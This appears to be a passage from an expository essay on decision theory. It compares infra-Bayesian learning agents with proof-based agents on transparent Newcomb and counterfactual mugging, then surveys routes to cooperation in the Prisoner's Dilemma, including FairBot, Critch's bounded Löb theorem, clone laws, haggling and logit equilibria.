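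If a problem is pseudocausal, any family of policies that becomes optimal for the infra-Bayesian model as the agent grows more patient also becomes optimal for the problem itself. In the proof, whenever a false prediction makes an agent following the optimal plan worse off, the agent contradicts the prediction with some positive probability, and that share of the remaining probability vanishes. If the share is 10%, only about 0.5% of the probability is left after 50 such rounds. Murphy can therefore gain from only a limited number of false predictions, whose effect becomes negligible over a long life.

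### A predictor that sometimes errs

Transparent Newcomb becomes pseudocausal if the predictor occasionally makes mistakes. Suppose it mistakenly fills box B with probability ε when it expects the agent to take both boxes on seeing a full box B. If Murphy falsely makes this prediction about an agent with the best plan, the agent has probability ε of seeing a full box and contradicting the prediction by taking only that box.

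If contradictions bring infinite reward, any ε above zero makes the expected reward of a false prediction infinite, so Murphy predicts correctly from the first round. If contradictory histories vanish instead, the agent needs repetition. In a single round, the best plan and always taking both boxes have the same worst-case loss. Over more rounds, repeated false predictions reduce the probability on which Murphy can cause loss. With ε = 1%, about 37% of the probability remains after 100 of them. In a game of 1,000 rounds, Murphy does the most harm to the best plan with about 100 false predictions, which produce an average loss of about 0.04 a round on a scale from 0 to 1. The loss from always taking both boxes is 0.99.

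The repair works only if the predictor errs in the agent's favour, by sometimes filling the box for someone it expects to take both. If it errs only by leaving the box empty for people who would take one, the agent still never sees a full box after a false prediction. The repair also takes longer to work when the mistake is rarer. If the mistake happens once in a million rounds, Murphy can make false predictions for hundreds of thousands of rounds before they matter much.

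To handle a perfect predictor, *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* extends the framework so that an event can have probability zero and still count as possible. Murphy then avoids any prediction that the agent could contradict, and the agent chooses the best plan. But an agent could not learn from any amount of data whether a full box is impossible or merely has probability zero, so the designer would have to specify which.

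### Proofs about actions that the agent won't take

Proof-based updateless agents search for proofs as they do in Newcomb's problem, but about whole policies. If the predictor runs the agent's program on the input "box B is full", the agent can prove that taking one box in that case leads to $1,000,000. The proof is about what the program outputs, so it holds whether or not the agent ever sees a full box.

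These agents have trouble reasoning about the policies they reject. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* gives a simple example in which an agent chooses between $5 and $10. Let φ be the sentence "if I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get nothing". Suppose that the agent takes $5 whenever it finds a proof of φ. If φ has a proof, the agent finds it and takes $5. The first half of φ is then true, and the second half is also true because the agent doesn't take $10. So if φ is provable, it is true. The agent's theory can prove this from the agent's program, so by Löb's theorem it also proves φ. The agent finds the proof and takes $5.

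An agent avoids this by following the rule of immediately taking any action it proves it won't take. If the theory proved "I won't take $10", the agent would take $10, making the proved statement false, so a sound theory contains no such proof. The argument for φ then fails because the theory would have to prove that the rule never applies, which in effect means proving its own consistency.

The rule creates a new problem. Suppose that a troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it only because of this rule. If the agent could prove that crossing leads to an explosion, any crossing would be due to the rule, so crossing would lead to an explosion. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that crossing leads to an explosion, and it never crosses a bridge that it could have crossed safely. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* suggests separating the agent's intention from its action,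 with a small random chance that they differ. An agent that intends to cross then usually gets across, while one that intends to stay put occasionally ends up on the bridge and gets blown up, so intending to cross is the better policy.

The Nirvana trick resembles the logicians' rule, because both reward or require the action that contradicts a claim about what the agent will do. The logicians' agent contradicts its proofs about itself, whereas the infra-Bayesian agent contradicts a prediction in the outside world, and can do so only if it reaches the predicted situation.

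The proof-based approach therefore states transparent Newcomb better, because it handles a perfect predictor and an unseen box without difficulty. Infra-Bayesianism can also state the perfect version if a hypothesis may assign outcomes directly to whole policies. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* proves that the best policy is then the updateless one, as long as changes to the agent's policy in the distant future have little effect on the present. A predictor that fills the box only if the agent will take one box in each of the next 100 rounds satisfies this condition, but one that requires the agent to do so forever doesn't. The post calls this analysis "cheating, in a sense", since it gives the agent the right hypothesis from the start. The proof-based agent has the same advantage, because it starts with the predictor's program.

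Infra-Bayesianism is the better approach for an agent that has to learn the game. In repeated counterfactual mugging, an ordinary learner that compares its actions after tails finds that paying costs $100 and refusing costs nothing, so it learns to refuse. If an infra-Bayesian learner's hypothesis class includes the mugging model, refusing has a regret of $4,950 a round, so a learner with vanishing regret must eventually pay. It can also test the model cheaply, because a policy of paying for ten rounds loses only about $500 on average if the mugger is a fraud. The promise goes untested only if all ten tosses land tails, which has a probability of one in 1,024.

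One critic thought the failure in transparent Newcomb showed that the theory deals with the statistics of environments and not with the logical reasons why a program succeeds. Kosoy answered that the models reflect the structure of each puzzle, so an agent should learn them much faster than by blind trial and error. But she accepted that the criticism was partly right, because an agent's beliefs have to take a form it can learn.

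A learner might still succeed against a perfect predictor by using a hypothesis that is slightly wrong. Suppose its hypothesis class includes the model with a 1% error rate and, like IUCB, it acts on the most promising hypothesis that the data haven't ruled out. Under this model, the agent can expect nearly $1,000,000 a round in a long game, so it plans to take one box whenever box B is full. A perfect predictor then fills the box every time, which the model also predicts for an agent with this plan. The agent never discovers that the predictor makes no mistakes, but it collects $1,000,000 every round.

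## The Prisoner's Dilemma between similar agents

Two agents that can predict each other both face something like Newcomb's problem. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, played here for a single round with simultaneous moves. The table gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

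Defecting pays one point more whatever the other player does, so causal decision theory and ordinary game theory both recommend it.

### Cooperation by proof

Suppose the players are programs, and each receives the other's source code before it moves. A program could cooperate if its opponent's text is identical to its own and defect otherwise. Two copies of this program cooperate, and neither side gains by submitting a different program, because the other would defect. Moshe Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium in 2004. However, adding a comment to one copy makes both defect. A program could instead simulate its opponent, but two programs that did this would simulate each other forever.

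*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies FairBot, a program that cooperates if Peano Arithmetic proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If the axioms are true, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although each does so only if there is a proof that the other will. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first".

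1. ⊢ □A → B and ⊢ □B → A, because each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.
2. ⊢ □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of both sentences gives a proof of each.
3. ⊢ □(A and B) → (A and B), from lines 1 and 2.
4. ⊢ A and B, by Löb's theorem.

Löb's theorem stopped the valve agent from trusting its successor's proofs in general. Here it helps, because the programs' rule guarantees that this one sentence is true if it is provable. The result also depends on FairBot cooperating only when it has a proof. By the same argument, two programs that defected only when they had a proof of the other's defection would both defect.

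The derivation uses only the rule each program follows, so the two FairBots can be written in different programming languages and can even search for proofs in different formal systems.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so gives up a point. A variant called PrudentBot avoids this by requiring a second proof, that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It looks for this proof in a stronger theory, Peano Arithmetic plus the statement that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. It needs the stronger theory because FairBot defects against a program that always defects only if Peano Arithmetic has no false proof that the program cooperates, and Peano Arithmetic can't rule out such a proof. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against programs that always cooperate. Barasz and colleagues found several obstacles to defining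 a sense in which any program of this kind is the best.

These programs depend on proofs of any length, so no computer could run them exactly. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, limits the search to proofs of fewer than *k* characters. Write □ₖ for "has a proof within that limit", and let p(k) be any statement about the number *k*. His version of Löb's theorem is

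$$\vdash \forall k\,\left(\Box_{f(k)}\,p(k) \rightarrow p(k)\right) \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \vdash \forall k>\hat{k}\;\; p(k)$$

for some threshold k̂, provided that *f* grows fast enough. With an efficient way of encoding proofs, anything that grows faster than the logarithm of *k* is enough. Now let p(k) be "two FairBots with limit *k* cooperate". The programs' rule gives the left side with f(k) = k, so two FairBots cooperate whenever their limit is large enough. Critch had put the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them guessed wrongly or gave an invalid argument.

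The searches succeed because one argument of fixed length covers every large *k*. Applying it to a particular *k* only requires writing that number into the proof, which takes about log₂ *k* characters, or 20 binary digits when *k* is a million.

The theorem also covers programs that differ from each other. Critch calls a program fair if finding a proof, within its search limit, that its opponent cooperates is enough to make it cooperate. The limit must include an allowance that grows slightly faster than the length of the opponent's code. Any two fair programs cooperate once both their limits are large enough, and how large depends on the two programs. These limits apply to proof length, not search time. Checking every possible proof of 100 characters is infeasible, because even a two-symbol alphabet gives about 10³⁰ strings of that length.

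Simulation can replace proof search if it is sure to stop. For example, a program might cooperate outright with probability 5%, and otherwise simulate its opponent playing against it and copy the result. Two such programs always cooperate, because every chain of simulations ends, after about 20 levels on average, with a program that cooperates outright. AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026) discusses recent research on simulation-based programs. Each program still needs the other's code and has to assume that this is the code that will run.

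### Copies that learn

A learner that plays the same opponent many times doesn't need the opponent's code. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* starts with two exact copies that make no random choices, or that draw on the same source of random numbers. In a symmetric game, each copy always does what the other does. Each therefore finds that cooperating gives a payoff of 2 and defecting gives 1, so even a simple learning algorithm ends up cooperating.

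If each copy tosses its own coins instead of using shared random numbers, and cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating yields 2*p* on average and defecting yields 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1. A learner that compares its actions will shift towards defecting, as Bell and colleagues found in their version of Newcomb's problem.

Kosoy proposes treating the copy as a predictor, both in this case and in games where the two players have different roles. Each agent already has a hypothesis that covers predictors, in which Murphy chooses the prediction and the Nirvana trick excludes wrong ones. She calls this hypothesis the clone law when it is applied to copies. A copy's policy now specifies an action for each role, such as "cooperate as row, defect as column", and Murphy must predict the whole policy before chance decides which role the agent gets.

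Whether the agent cooperates depends on whether Murphy predicts before or after the roles are drawn. If Murphy could wait until the agent was the row player, Murphy would predict that the agent would have defected as column, so the other copy would defect. The agent would never play column, so it couldn't contradict this prediction. Cooperating as row would guarantee 0 and defecting would guarantee 1, so the agent would defect. The same failure occurs in transparent Newcomb, where the agent never sees the full box. If Murphy has to predict before the draw, the agent may become the column player and contradict a false prediction, so Murphy predicts the agent's action correctly for both roles.

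The agent then chooses the policy with the highest average payoff over the two roles. Let *w* be its prior probability of being the row player.

| Policy | Payoff to row, column | Value if *w* = 0.5 | Value if *w* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate in both roles | 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Defect as row, cooperate as column | 3, 0 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Cooperate as row, defect as column | 0, 3 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
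| Defect in both roles | 1, 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In this game the copies cooperate in both roles if *w* is between one third and two thirds. If *w* is 0.8, the row copy defects and the column copy cooperates. The column copy knows its role when it acts and could get 1 instead of 0 by defecting, but it follows the policy that was best before the draw, just as an updateless agent pays the mugger.

An agent can't learn *w* from experience, because it sees which role it got but not how likely that role was. A class containing the clone laws for both 0.5 and 0.8 is therefore not learnable, since defecting as row has a regret of 0.5 under the first law and cooperating as row has a regret of at least 0.4 under the second. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests that all the clone laws for a game act together like one law with the average *w*. Equal belief in 0.5 and 0.8 gives 0.65, which is barely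 low enough for the copies to cooperate. Kosoy describes the prior over roles as a notion of fairness. The theory doesn't require an even split, though one seems natural because every game has one row player and one column player.

No theorem yet shows that an agent can learn the clone law efficiently. Murphy's prediction covers the agent's whole policy, so a model with finitely many states can't represent it. Kosoy lists finding suitable hypothesis classes as an open problem.

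### Agents that are only similar

Exact copies can have different goals if each learns its goal when it starts. For example, a single program might be started as either a buyer or a seller, with a policy that covers both cases. Under the clone law, the goal is then part of the role.

Agents with different priors are not exact copies, so Kosoy suggests measuring the distance between policies and trying to prove that agents with similar priors end up with similar policies, and so play nearly as well as copies would. She gives a short argument for an easy case, in which only one outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other outcome makes one player better off without making another worse off, and the possible payoff matrices all rank the outcomes in the same way. An agent that always plays its part in that outcome can then count on the others to do the same. The Prisoner's Dilemma is harder,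 because every outcome except mutual defection is Pareto efficient. Similar priors also don't always give similar policies in this game. With *w* = 0.66 the best policy as row is to cooperate, and with *w* = 0.67 it is to defect. A general theorem would have to exclude such borderline cases or allow for this abrupt change in policy.

*Infra-Bayesian haggling*, a post based on Kosoy's ideas, does not build similarity into the agents' priors. Each agent plays a repeated game with its own finite list of hypotheses about the other. A hypothesis is a machine with a few states that specifies which moves the other player might make next, without giving probabilities, and it fails as soon as the other player makes a move it rules out. The agent acts on the most promising hypothesis that has not yet failed. The list always includes the hypothesis that anything can happen, which never fails. In the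 Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent acting on this hypothesis defects, which guarantees it a payoff of 1.

Both agents begin with a hypothesis such as "the other always cooperates", which promises 3, so both defect and both hypotheses fail. They then try hypotheses that promise 2.9, 2.8 and so on. Two agents can't both get 2.5, because their payoffs never total more than 4. If their demands fall at similar rates, each gets about 2 and they cooperate almost all the time. If one agent lowers its demands faster, they may settle on 1.5 and 2.25, with the less demanding agent always cooperating and the other defecting every fourth round. An agent that gives up very quickly may end up defecting for ever.

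Even if their demands are compatible, the agents also have to start cooperating at the same time. The post relies on "password" hypotheses, such as "if I play cooperate, defect, defect, the other will cooperate from then on for as long as I do". Most of these fail when the agent tries them. If both agents happen to finish a password in the same round, each sees the cooperation it expected, and both hypotheses continue to hold.

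The post proves that if one of the agent's hypotheses is true, then an agent that looks far enough ahead earns almost as much as that hypothesis guarantees. The shortfall is at most

$$3\,(1-\gamma)\,|H|\,N^2 R$$

where |H| is the number of hypotheses, N the largest number of states in any of them and R the range of rewards. With 1,000 hypotheses of up to 10 states and a range of 3, the agent has to look about 100 million rounds ahead to bring this bound below 0.01. The theorem also requires every hypothesis to let the agent return to the starting state. An opponent that cooperates until the first defection and then defects for ever breaks this condition, and the haggling agent defects in the first round. It then never earns more than 1 a round against an opponent that would have given it 2.

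The post only conjectures that the players will cooperate. When a single outcome is Pareto efficient, it predicts that they will find it if their priors keep enough weight on passwords of varied lengths as the hypotheses grow more complex. In other two-player games, it predicts that either the players will end near a Pareto-efficient outcome or one of them will get only what it could guarantee itself. Kosoy, who supervised the work, wrote in a review that the argument was informal and that there was "not even a rigorous conjecture at present".

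With three players even the informal argument fails. Suppose Alice, Bob and Charlie each ask for 1, 2 or 3 points. They get what they ask for if their requests are 3, 3, 1 or 1, 1, 3. If Alice and Bob both ask for 2, they get 2 each and Charlie gets nothing. Any other combination gives everyone nothing. All three start by asking for 3. If they lower their requests at the same rate, Alice and Bob stop at 2, although 3, 3, 1 is better for everyone.

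Another of Kosoy's conjectures uses imperfect choice instead of haggling. In a logit equilibrium, players choose better strategies more often, with probabilities proportional to exp(β × payoff), where β measures how sensitive they are to differences in payoff. Suppose two players in a long repeated Prisoner's Dilemma choose between always defecting and tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. With γ = 0.999, the average payoffs are as follows.

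| Strategy | Against always defect | Against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1.000 | 1.002 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.999 | 2.000 |

Two players who always defect are in an ordinary equilibrium, because switching to tit-for-tat loses 0.001. With β = 100, this loss hardly matters, and a player facing a defector still picks tit-for-tat about 47% of the time. Tit-for-tat earns nearly half a point more against an opponent who mixes the strategies like this, so it soon takes almost all the probability. With β = 10,000, the loss of 0.001 makes tit-for-tat about 22,000 times less likely than defecting, and mutual defection persists. Cooperation therefore requires players sensitive enough to respond to the gain from cooperating, but not so sensitive that the loss from one round deters them.

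*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* conjectures that every logit equilibrium also approaches a Pareto-efficient outcome in any repeated game whose strategies are machines with enough states. A proof would cover only equilibria, so one would still have to show that learners reach them.

### Predicting oneself along with others

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, cooperation comes from an agent's predictions of its own actions. When the agent considers an action, it conditions on taking it, which can change what it expects similar agents to do.

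Suppose the agent gives probability *s* to the other player being a copy that will make the same choice, and otherwise expects it to cooperate with some fixed probability *q*. The expected payoffs are

$$\text{cooperate: } 2s+(1-s)\,2q \qquad\qquad \text{defect: } s+(1-s)(1+2q)$$

The difference is 2*s* − 1, so the agent cooperates if it thinks the other player is more likely than not to be a copy, whatever *q* is. The paper derives cooperation between identical twins in this way, but it assumes the decision rule. An agent with the same beliefs that used causal decision theory would defect, because it would ignore what its action reveals about the other player.

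The main theorem about learning assumes a grain of truth, which here means that the agent's beliefs give some probability to the universe it is really in. They must also give some probability to every possible history, since otherwise the agent can't condition on actions it never expects to take. Under these assumptions, the agents' behaviour converges to what the paper calls an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is nearly the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. Such an equilibrium allows cooperation but doesn't require it. Two agents could both defect forever, each believing that its own cooperation wouldn't stop the other from defecting, and neither would test this belief. Convergence to an equilibrium based on the agents' true similarities needs further conditions.

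A universal version of the agent considers every computable universe and gives simpler ones more weight. The paper proves that this weighting makes the agent treat its own policy as evidence about its environment. The description of a universe with two copies of a 1,000-bit program needs to include the program only once, so that universe gets far more weight than one that pairs the program with any particular unrelated program of the same length. But the theorem shows only that there is some connection, not that *s* is above one half, as the agent in the example needs. The universal version also could not be built, because it relies on reflective oracles, or on a similar idealised predictor that the paper introduces, to satisfy the grain-of-truth condition.

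### Cooperation with unlike programs

| Route to cooperation | What the agents need | What is established |
|---|---|---|
| FairBot and its bounded version | Each other's source code and a long proof search | Theorem for any two fair programs with large enough limits |
| Copies that mirror each other | Repeated symmetric play and shared random numbers | Simple informal argument |
| Clone law | Exact copies and a prior over roles | Best policy known; no efficient way to learn the law |
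| Inexact copies | Similar priors | Sketch, with an argument for one easy case |
| Haggling | Repeated play and enough suitable hypotheses | Theorem about guaranteed payoff; cooperation only argued informally |
| Logit equilibrium | Noisy choice among finite-state strategies | Conjecture |
| Embedded Bayesian agents | A grain of truth and evidential choice | Theorem about convergence to equilibria that allow cooperation |

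The learning approaches don't require agents to read each other's programs, which is the most restrictive requirement of the proof-based approach. People, companies and most machines can't give each other a readable and trustworthy program, but they do meet repeatedly and often resemble one another. FairBot was also written for one particular game, while a haggling agent would use the same algorithm in any repeated game.

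But none of the learning results matches Critch's theorem, which guarantees cooperation between programs that may share no code. His programs share a principle, since each cooperates whenever it can prove that the other will. A FairBot would defect against a program whose cooperation was hard to prove. Sharing this principle is still a much weaker condition than being copies, and each program can check for the principle's effects by reading the other's code. A learner has to find out from behaviour whether its opponent would reciprocate, and one early defection may end the chance of cooperation.

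*Fixed points in mortal population games* describes two results that also limit how well unlike learners can understand each other when they try to predict each other fully. Foster and Young proved that rational players with uncertain payoffs fail to learn each other's strategies in almost all two-player games of a certain kind. Nachbar showed, roughly, that if the set of possible strategies is rich enough, the players can't all predict their opponents and also have their own best responses in the set. Incomplete models don't require full prediction. Haggling takes advantage of this, but its players try one hypothesis after another until two of them fit, instead of coming to understand their opponents.

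Kosoy hopes that a rigorous version of haggling, combined with her theory of agents that treat themselves as programs in a physical world, would extend to a single meeting between programs that can read each other's code. The agents would then have to go through the rounds of haggling in their reasoning before they move.
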